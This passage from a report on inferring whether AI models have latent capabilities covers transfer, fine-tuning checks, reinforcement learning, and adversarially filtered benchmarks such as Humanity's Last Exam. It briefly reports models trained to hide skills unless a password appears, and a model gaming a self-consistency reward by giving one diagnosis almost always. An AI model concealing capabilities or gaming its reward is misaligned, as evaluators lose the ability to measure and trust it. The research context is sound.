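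### Evidence from unusual tasks

As a better test, Epoch AI proposed finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it follow general capability. It warned that nobody outside a laboratory knows what would be unusual for a model, and that benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention than others. Several results from 2026 come close to such a test.

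Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three human psychological tests for AI models: solving visual pattern puzzles, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, overall scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks. But scores on the puzzles shown as images had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to rule out a true correlation as high as 0.7, so this is only weak evidence of separate abilities.

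The box test shows that general capability can transfer to one part of a task but not another. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text describing the same situation. It could evidently do the reasoning but often could not read the picture. Someone judging t for a neglected task should therefore consider each part of the task separately, because weakness in one part is enough to make a strong model fail.

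Games also provide evidence of transfer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Few customers would pay for that skill, so transfer is a likely cause, although a lab could have trained on games without announcing it.

Robot control is a more demanding case. Google built RT-2, an early system of its kind, by further training a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September as a model for general work on computers, including 3D modelling. Astra was then briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised systems. However, it paused for seconds before each movement,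 which made it far too slow for most practical uses.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts general language models first and second in the company's index of robot systems. On precision tasks, it found no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but the leading system's odds rose 21-fold in the next three months. The improvement came with new models, which may have been better prepared or more capable, so it does not show that the August models had a latent capability.

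*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the most detailed results. The models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. A small effort budget would allow that much practice, so a pass is direct evidence for C.

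The results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. But only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A forecaster who chose one value of t for all robotics tasks would have been badly wrong about some of these.

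The score also depends on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic reports that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a trained controller. A low score without such a controller partly reflects elicitation quality, q.

None of these tests is as clean as Epoch AI wanted. OpenAI employs robotics staff, and outsiders can't rule out that it trained GPT-6 Astra on robot data. Still, the extreme contingent and extreme deep worlds look equally unlikely, because strong models keep doing well at tasks that few people would have paid to train them on, yet fail completely at neighbouring ones.

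### Why transfer counts twice

General capability can transfer to specific tasks. A generally strong model is therefore more likely to have the capability being tested, so the prior should be higher. It is also more likely to show that capability without special effort, so a low score is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability.

Take the neglected domain with a good harness again, where a is 0.1, q is 0.9, f is 0.02 and the prior is 0.6. If t is 0.8, the sensitivity is

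s = q[1 − (1 − a)(1 − t)] = 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.74

and the likelihood ratio of a low score is (1 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.27. The odds of C fall from 1.5 to 0.40, and its probability from 0.60 to 0.29. With t at 0.2, the probability would have fallen only to 0.53.

That comparison changes t but leaves the prior alone. A real comparison between a weak model and a strong one would usually change both:

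| Model | Prior for C | t | Ratio | Probability of C after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Strong | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The low score lowers the probability that the strong model has the capability by 28 percentage points, compared with 6 for the weak model, but the strong model is still more likely to have it. If the strong model's prior had been below about 0.66, it would have ended up less likely than the weak model to have the capability. General strength can therefore raise or lower the final estimate, depending on whether it affects the prior or the sensitivity more.

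A correlation between benchmarks is not an estimate of t, because t is conditional on C being true, while the correlation also reflects tasks that modest effort would never bring within reach. The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above. The last column keeps the prior at 0.6 and a, q and f unchanged in every row to isolate the effect of t.

| What is known about the model and the task | Range for t | Probability of C after a low score |
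|---|---|---|
| The model is weak for its time, or the task depends on a kind of input or action that it handles badly | 0.05–0.3 | 0.57–0.51 |
| The model is strong, and the task combines familiar skills with an unfamiliar one | 0.3–0.6 | 0.51–0.39 |
| The model is strong, it does each part of the task well elsewhere, and it has succeeded at similar tasks without preparation | 0.6–0.9 | 0.39–0.22 |

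Someone unsure which of Epoch AI's two worlds we are in can average the two values of t, weighting each by the probability of its world if C is true. With equal weights on 0.9 and 0.1, t is 0.5 and the probability of C is 0.44.

### Using each score once

The same strong scores can raise both the prior and t without being double counted. The chance that a model has the capability and still scores low is the chance that it has the capability, multiplied by the chance of a low score if it does. General strength affects both factors, so both should account for it.

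If a forecaster takes the prior from an index that includes the benchmark, the low score has already reduced that prior, and applying the likelihood ratio counts the score twice. The error may be slight with 41 benchmarks, but a new model may have scores on only a handful. Calculating the index without the benchmark, as Zhu did, avoids the problem. The gap between the expected and actual score is also the same evidence described another way, so it does not justify a further reduction.

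Forecasters can also count the strong scores twice. Suppose an expert who knows how good a model is puts the chance of C at 0.8, compared with 0.6 for a typical model. The 0.8 already reflects the model's strength, which raised the odds by a factor of about 2.7. If the forecaster applies that factor again, the prior becomes 0.91, and after a low score with a likelihood ratio of 0.27 the estimate is 0.74 instead of 0.52.

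Training on neighbouring domains can cause a similar mistake. If a laboratory's work on spreadsheets might have prepared a model for a neglected accounting test, that possibility belongs in *t*. Counting it in *a* as well would make the low score look like stronger evidence than it is.

### When a surprising failure points to the test

A low score is evidence about the test as well as the model. The value q = 0.9 could mean that one test setup in ten has a fault that stops any capable model from passing, while the others work perfectly. In the example with t = 0.8 and a prior of 0.6, a low score raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 18%, so most low scores have other causes.

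Now suppose the forecaster was almost sure of a pass, with a prior of 0.95 and a t of 0.95. Out of 1,000 such models, 950 have the capability. Faulty setups block 95 of them, and another 38 fail because nothing had prepared them. Of the 50 without the capability, 49 score low, including 5 with a faulty setup. The setup was therefore faulty in 100 of the 182 low scores, or 55%. The probability of C after a low score is still 73%. OpenAI's staff were in roughly this position when they saw GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzling result on ARC-AGI-3.

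A forecaster can abuse this argument by deciding after every failure that the model was too good to fail. Confidence that the model would succeed has to come from evidence available before the score, such as a prediction from other benchmarks with a small margin of error. The forecaster also has to start with a realistic estimate of how often setups are faulty. If only one setup in 100 were faulty, the same surprising failure would raise the chance of a fault to about 10%, and the most likely explanation would be an ordinary gap in the model's skills.

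The pattern of failures can also help distinguish a faulty test setup from a missing capability. When one model does far worse than others of similar capability, a likely cause is a fault in how that model connects to the test. If all of them fail, they may lack something the task needs. That seems the better explanation for the dishwasher and laundry results, because the same models succeeded at other tasks with the same simulated robot. There could still be a fault specific to those two tasks, and watching the recorded episodes would be an easy way to look for one.

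## Checking with a small amount of training

A low score in a domain that developers neglected doesn't show how well the model would do with preparation. Anyone able to train the model can find out by giving it a small amount of training in that domain and testing it again to see how much the score changes. If the model then reaches the target T within the effort budget B, claim C is true.

Fine-tuning is good at bringing out a skill a model already has. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers gave models skills that they showed only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, fine-tuning recovered the skills best, worked examples in the prompt did moderately well, and steering did not work.

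### What equal preparation changes

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest version of this check, giving 61 models equal preparation for each of 24 benchmarks. They trained each model on up to 50,000 examples per benchmark and went through the data five times. They tried three learning rates (how far each training step moves the model) and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

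Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks' rankings of models agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. The average tau rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 afterwards, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

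One of the largest changes was on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Before fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-14B, one of the largest models in the study, ranked around 50th of 61 on NQ-Open, just behind a version of GPT-2 with 335 million parameters. After the same fine-tuning as the other models, it ranked around 14th, so its low initial score was a very poor guide to what it could do with preparation.

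A single factor explained 70% of the variance in scores before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards, or 93% among the Qwen models alone. Models with more pretraining compute scored higher on this factor. A forecaster predicting how well a model would do after training in a neglected domain should therefore give heavy weight to its general capability.

The study is a poorer guide to how often a low-scoring model has a latent capability. The models were small, and 50,000 examples is far more than light fine-tuning would use. Zhang and colleagues also started with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples, which a neglected domain often lacks. They dropped seven of the nine in which the model writes out its answer, because these took a lot of compute and were too hard for the smallest models. They dropped six more because of fine-tuning anomalies, such as over 20% of models failing to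 improve. That is reasonable when comparing rankings, but it removes some of the failures that a forecaster would want to count.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepare models without a training set. They first use reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which shows the model what kind of answer the task requires. The model then attempts each of the benchmark's questions 32 times. They treat the most common answer to each question as correct and reward the attempts that gave it.

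They tried this on a test of diagnosis from hospital records, which has no training set. MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%, and Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%. The single labelled example was essential for another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without it, the model learned to make its answers match each other, diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%.

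On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation, compared with 32 times for conventional fine-tuning. It is unsuitable for programming, where two correct answers rarely match, and for any domain where the model's most common answer is usually wrong. It also trains the model on the test questions, though without their answers. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a mathematics benchmark, the models did almost as well on the other half, so memorising the questions does not explain the gains on that benchmark.

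### What a small run predicts about later models

Fine-tuning a model today can also show what a later model will do without it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied four tasks on which weaker models only guess and stronger ones begin to succeed. They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, its average error in predicting text, which falls as the model improves. They described the score on a task as

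score = r + A × max(E − L, 0)

where r is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the skill appears, and A is how fast the score rises from there. Fine-tuning raised E, so the skill appeared in weaker models, and more examples raised it further. With D examples,

E = c + b × (log D)^α

where b, c and α are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then predicts when models will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

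Snell and colleagues fitted these equations to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted E was within 0.1 of the true value, on a scale where the models' losses ranged from about 2.4 to 1.5. They then withheld the strongest of the small copies to see how early the method worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, it could predict success from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute, but on the other two tasks it needed models trained with about half.

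That is a short range for a forecast. Snell and colleagues contrast it with an OpenAI forecast that spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute, for a task on which small models already scored above chance. A score that is low but clearly above guessing is therefore much more useful for prediction than a score of zero. The models Snell and colleagues used are also several generations old. Still, if training on a few hundred examples raises a model's score above chance, its successors may well be able to do the task without that training.

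Predicting the result of fine-tuning without doing any would take less compute. Zhang and colleagues found that base models that were better at predicting ordinary text also did better on benchmarks after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. But their models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so this partly means that bigger models did better. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model. Choosing the variant that better predicted ordinary text gave the wrong winner in more than 60% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The best alternatives were still wrong in about 25–30% of pairs, so there is no good substitute for the training run when models are similar in size.

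### How little training can be enough

A model that already has a skill may need very little training to show it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much adaptation a model needs by the length of the program that adapts it to a task, including any prompt, training examples or changed weights. The pretrained models they studied scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A much larger program, about the size of an image file, added only another 6 points.

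*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of parameters that training may change. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed as much as half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Changing thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

These figures show how small a change can be, but they don't measure how much work it takes to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted only the finished program, though they tried many settings to find the best ones. Pretraining also covers school mathematics well, so a neglected domain may need more training. As the comparison of 56 models shows, a thousand examples sometimes close only part of a gap.

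### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If B includes reinforcement learning, the forecaster has to consider a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) summarises an influential 2025 result by Yue and colleagues. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but when k reached the hundreds, the original models solved more problems than the trained ones. On this view, reinforcement learning makes existing abilities reliable but adds almost no new ones.

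Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from, on mathematics and physics. When the original model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from whether the trained model finished within the token limit. Otherwise, the gain came mainly from answering correctly more often. Problems that the original model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of those successes held up.

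Some of the evidence on this side is weaker than it looks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test had 30 problems, that drop is a difference of one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

*KARL* (2026), however, reports that training agents to search for information raised their best score in k attempts at every k, and that they began to solve problems they had never solved before. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, but after supervised fine-tuning it only made the model more reliable. How much reinforcement learning adds seems to depend on the task and on what earlier training has already brought out.

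Learning from a stronger model's solutions has a better record of adding abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that this kind of training raises pass@k. Wang and Heckel's results also support this. In published scores, models fine-tuned for mathematics beat their original model by an average of 27 points, but nearly all of that lead disappeared once every model had the same preparation. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model.

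Claim C can be true even if the ability isn't new. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of 64 today and in most attempts after training, C may be true on either view. But reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) calculated how many it needs in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*.

They trained small models from scratch on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, and the player has to try a hammer instead. The training compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle, so a group can teach the model to switch tools only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If p is the chance that one attempt does so, a run with G groups of N attempts can expect

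successful groups = G × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

Across 400 runs, the expected number of successful groups predicted which runs would learn to switch. One run in ten learned when about 10 successful groups were expected, half did at 35, and nine in ten did at 80. Most runs learned to switch either for every kind of obstacle or for none. When the original model switched too rarely, no run learned, but 15 out of 20 did with four to eight times the budget.

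Suppose a model solves tasks in a neglected domain once in 500 attempts. With groups of 16 attempts, about 3% of groups contain a success. A run of 200 groups would produce about six such groups, so it will probably fail even if a longer run would work. Producing 80 would take about 2,500 groups, or 40,000 attempts. These thresholds come from models with at most 85 million parameters and changed with the training settings, so they are only a rough guide for a large model. But the expected number of groups with a success is easy to estimate beforehand, and if it is only a handful, a failed run is weak evidence against latent capability.

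### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Training may teach the model a skill it lacked when it scored low, rather than reveal one it already had. This difference doesn't matter for C as long as the run stayed within B, but it does affect what the forecaster should expect on other tasks. The model will probably do well on neighbouring tasks too if the training revealed a broad skill, but each new task may need its own training if it taught a narrow one.

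The best-developed way to tell them apart is to measure how much information the model takes from the data. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use the model's loss on each answer, which in bits is 0 if the model was certain of the right answer and 1 if it gave that answer a 50% probability. For each training example, they take the loss just before the model trains on it and subtract the finished model's average loss on new questions. The sum over all examples is the excess description length (EDL), which estimates how much generally useful information the model has absorbed.

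Suppose a model has a skill but does not know what kind of answer is expected. It learns this from five examples, absorbing 5 bits in total whether the run has 10 examples or 1,000, so the average per example falls from 0.5 bits to 0.005. A model without the skill might absorb nothing useful from 10 examples but 0.8 bits per example in a run of 1,000. An average that falls from the start as runs get longer suggests that training is revealing an existing skill, while one that rises first suggests that training is teaching a new one.

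*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and finds that a single example can sometimes reveal much of a skill the model already has, whereas teaching a new skill takes orders of magnitude more information. To investigate the cause, Donoway and colleagues taught a model a relevant skill beforehand. The information it needed for the target task then fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching a skill to that of revealing one. However, the measure depends on the training method, and they have not yet extended it to reinforcement learning.

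The speed of improvement is a rougher sign, because models also learn the format of an answer quickly. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mostly fixed the format. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient scoring, which accepts a right answer in the wrong format. Scoring every answer both strictly and leniently separates gains in formatting from gains in correctness.

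Testing a model on tasks of a different type from its training examples shows how broad the gain is. The models in Yang's study had trained mainly on competition mathematics, yet all 16 whose original versions seldom ran out of tokens also became more reliable on physics. Narrow memorising would not produce that gain, but a well-taught skill can also carry over to other tasks. The result is therefore better evidence of breadth than of what the model could do before training.

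Giving a weaker model the same training shows how much a model can learn from the data alone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used an extreme version, a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights. Its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model, so nearly all of the skill came from pretraining. On an instruction-following test, the random copy scored 26.6% and the pretrained model 68.5%, so more than a third of the pretrained model's score may need no prior skill. A much weaker language model is usually a more informative control than random weights, which any language model will beat.

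The last kind of evidence is whether the model sometimes succeeded before training. If it did, training did not create the skill from nothing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looks at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. But it was already right in 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were hardly beyond its reach. The method also fails when answers are easy to guess. With four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time.

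### Running the check

A forecaster with a few weeks and a model that can be fine-tuned could proceed as follows:

1. Repair the harness before training, and check that it accepts a correct answer.
2. Give the untrained model 64 or more attempts at several dozen problems. Record how often it succeeds, and read some of the successes to rule out guessing.
3. Collect about 1,000 training examples, or whatever B allows. Keep back some validation questions, at least 200 test questions of the same type, and a smaller set of a different type.
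4. Train separate copies on 100, 300 and 900 examples, with two or three learning rates. If possible, use examples from more than one source.
5. Train a much weaker model in the same way. Also train one copy of the main model on examples with shuffled answers, which can teach the format but not the skill.
6. Stop when the validation score has levelled off at the largest size, or when B runs out. Use the test questions only once, at the end.

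The result can depend heavily on where the training examples come from. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on different sets of 1,000 examples, its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points. A low score after one training run may only mean that the examples were badly chosen.

Repairing the harness comes first because training often cannot make up for a broken one. In the earlier example of a neglected domain, q was 0.5. Suppose this means that half of all harnesses would block any model. If C is true and the model has scored low, the chance that its harness is one of these rises from 50% to 58%. Even flawless training would then succeed only 42% of the time when tested on the same harness.

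### Reading success, partial gain and failure

If the model reaches T on the unseen questions, and the test questions did not leak into the training data, C is true. If the weaker control model also reaches T, the examples probably taught most of the skill, and other models could learn it as easily. If the control copy trained on shuffled answers improves just as much, the gain comes only from learning the format or a habit of giving common answers, and T was too low to be informative.

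If training produces only a partial gain, the trend in scores can help predict whether more examples would close the gap. Suppose T is 50% and the model scores 12%, 21% and 30% after 100, 300 and 900 examples. Each tripling of the data adds 9 points, so at that rate the model would reach 50% with about 10,000 examples. C is probably false if B allows 1,000 examples, but a full effort by the developer would probably succeed. If the scores were instead 29%, 30% and 30%, more of the same examples would not help, and the next step would be to examine what the remaining failures have in common.

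The more likely a run was to succeed, the more its failure lowers the probability of C. The table starts from the neglected domain with a mediocre harness, where the probability of C was 0.57 after the low score. It keeps the false-pass rate at 0.02. The chances of success are judgements, except for the 0.42.

| Run that failed | Chance of success if C is true | Probability of C after the failure |
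|---|---|---|
| Whole budget, repaired harness, well-chosen examples | 0.8 | 0.21 |
| Flawless training, original harness | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| A small part of the budget, or doubtful examples | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Reinforcement learning with about 10 successful groups expected | 0.1 | 0.55 |

A competent run that fails is much stronger evidence against C than the original low score. A careless one adds almost nothing.

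Some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their best models, as Zhang and colleagues complain. The forecaster can then train the strongest open model available instead. If the open model reaches T, a more capable closed model very probably could too, unless it handles the task's inputs or tools worse. If the open model fails, the closed model may still have the skill, so the failure should count for less than a failure by the closed model itself.

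## Tests built to be failed, and what became of past low scores

People often hear of a benchmark because the best models fail it. In many cases, the makers kept only questions that current models got wrong, which partly guaranteed a low score before the official test began and makes that score weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters can separately use what later happened to low scores on well-known benchmarks to check estimates based on developer attention, transfer and elicitation quality.

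### Choosing questions for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred academic subjects, from category theory to the anatomy of hummingbirds. To collect them, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) offered experts co-authorship and a share of $500,000 in prizes for difficult questions with short answers that are easy to check.

Experts first had to try each question on leading AI models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in the journal version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that a question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if only one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1,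 with two more versions of o1 for questions without images.

Experts made over 70,000 attempts to write questions for Humanity's Last Exam, which produced about 13,000 that stumped the models. Reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates before choosing the final set. The models therefore did too well for the question to qualify in roughly four attempts out of five. This fraction is not any one model's score, because a single right answer was usually enough to disqualify a question, and some experts probably reworded a question until the models failed. But it gives a very different impression from the launch scores, which ranged from 2.7% to 8.0% for the four main models in the filter. "Humanity's Last Exam" describes the low scores as "partially by design".

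Those four models would have scored zero on every exact-answer question if they always gave the same answer to the same question. They scored a little more because their answers vary between attempts. The multiple-choice questions, about 24% of the total, had at least five options each. A program that guessed on those and left the rest blank could score almost 5%, which is more than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro scored on the whole exam.

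Models that weren't used to filter the questions also scored low, so the questions were evidently hard for models in general. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, and on the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%.

### What filtering does to a capable model's score

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions. Model A can answer 600 of them and gets each of those right 90% of the time. It gets each of the other 400 right 10% of the time, so its score on the full set would be 58%.

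The makers try every question on A once and discard the ones it gets right. That leaves 60 questions that A would usually get right and 360 that it would usually get wrong. When the makers test A again on these 420, it should get 54 of the first group and 36 of the second right, a score of 21%, even though A hasn't changed.

Suppose model B can also answer 600 of the 1,000 questions, but only 480 of those are questions A can answer. A much weaker model, W, can answer only 100, all of which A can answer too.

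| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 420 that A missed |
|---|---|---|
| A, used as the filter | 58% | 21% |
| B, equally good but with different gaps | 58% | 40% |
| W, much weaker | 18% | 12% |

B now looks twice as good as A, and A's lead over W has shrunk from 40 points to about 9. If the target T is 50% on the filtered questions, A was almost certain to score low whether or not a few weeks of work would have brought it to T, so the likelihood ratio for its low score is close to 1. The filter makes the questions harder for A, which is a reason for a lower prior, but the official score adds little to that. The makers had to discard 580 of the 1,000 questions, and that number is better evidence of what A can do in the field.

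Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 language models and four existing tests. To filter a test with a given model, they trained many simple classifiers on that model's internal representations of the questions. They discarded the questions that enough of the classifiers got right, then repeated this on the rest. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

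The ranking of the models also depended on the choice of filter. Scores on the hardest version of MNLI fell between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. Models built on the same base model as the filter did especially badly, as A does in the example. The effect was smaller on two tests of common sense, where most models stayed well above chance and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two tests whose writers had worked against a live model, as HLE's contributors did, but they had too few such tests to draw strong conclusions.

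Filtering can also raise the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 3% of submitted questions have this fault, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes most of the sound questions but almost none of the faulty ones, so the faulty share rises to about 13%. Phang and colleagues found that their filter disproportionately kept questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

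After two rounds of checking, HLE's makers estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public answers, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Disputed answers are not always wrong, and in several cases one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that resolved the dispute. But if most of the disputed answers were wrong, even a perfect model would score only about 85%.

### Recovering the lost information

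Testing the model on a random sample of all submitted questions, including the rejected ones, would remove most of the selection bias. The makers already have these questions, and the score would show how the model does on ordinary expert questions in the field. Anyone who lacks access to the rejected questions can write new ones without consulting a model.

Later models' scores are more informative because the questions were not selected to make those models fail. But later models may share the weaknesses of earlier models from the same developer, and the developer may have trained them on the published questions. Because of that possible training, the Center for AI Safety and colleagues list models released after Humanity's Last Exam separately. They also keep a private set of questions to check for overfitting.

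Human results can show whether the questions are fair. Chollet and colleagues report that every task in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, was solved by at least two of the two to ten ordinary people who tried it. Models therefore weren't failing because the puzzles were unsolvable or the answer key was wrong. However, the human figure of 100% also reflects selection, because the makers tested the tasks on people before choosing the final set. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives the average individual's score as 60%, a fairer comparison with a single model.

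### Three scores that rose within two years

The early scores below come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks: Phan and colleagues' paper on HLE, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The later scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and, for ARC-AGI-2, from ARC Prize.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Months between |
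|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 8.0% (o1, January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 22 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 13 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 18 |

Each later score comes from a different model than the early one, so the table is good evidence that AI improved quickly, but it does not show that o1 or o3 already had the skill. Developers may have added it to the later models through more pretraining, more reinforcement learning or practice on similar tasks. Only further work on the old model could show whether claim C was true of it.

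On HLE, the rise was fairly steady. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in 2025, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026) puts the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38% in early 2026. Some of the later gain came from tools. A web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. Larger computing budgets also added about 12 points on average in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

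If o1 had gained as much from tools and computing as these later models did, and the two gains were additive, it would have reached only about 28%. Most of the rise therefore probably came from the models, including any preparation their developers gave them. The public questions have been online since early 2025. In its tests with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up. Those precautions don't remove what a model learned about the questions in training.

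Safety rules also affected some scores by making models refuse questions, which is not evidence that the models lacked the skill to answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on HLE despite refusing 9% of the questions, and that its standing on benchmarks dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two other strong models from 2026, both score about 21%, and Fable 5.2 scores roughly twice that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that some other benchmarks barely moved between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and takes the jump on this one as proof that the new model can handle tasks that were previously impossible. The change of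 model is the most likely cause of the jump, but "impossible" is too strong, because Opus 5.5's failure on those projects in one setup does not show how it would have done after a few weeks of work on its harness.

The score can also overstate capability, since a model that matches professionals on 41% of one set of freelance projects can still fall short in an ordinary office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

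ARC-AGI-2 provides direct evidence about a single model. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task. Chollet and colleagues verified that a harness from the company Poetiq raised its score to 54%, at $31 per task. If T was 50% and the budget covered such a harness, C was true of Gemini 3 Pro when it scored 31%. Poetiq reported a similar gain for Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost.

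The harness has the model revise its solution repeatedly in response to feedback. ARC puzzles suit this method because each comes with solved examples, which the system can use to check a proposed rule. The method would probably help much less in a neglected domain where the system has no way to check its answers.

By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for much longer, had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Some of the improvement may also reflect training on similar puzzles, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects. Models, preparation, harnesses and spending all changed within 18 months, so nobody can tell precisely from the published scores how much each contributed.

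Vahdati and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the early results. They found that every type of method scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on its predecessor, and inferred a fundamental limitation in combining several rules. But their own figures for Gemini 3 Deep Think showed a much smaller drop, from 96% on the older benchmark to 84.6% on the newer one, and nine months later GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly closed the gap. They also suggested that heavy spending may be hiding the limitation. That objection is fair for small budgets, since the winner of the 2025 contest spent only $0.20 per task and scored 24%.

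### ARC-AGI-1, where scores stayed low for five years

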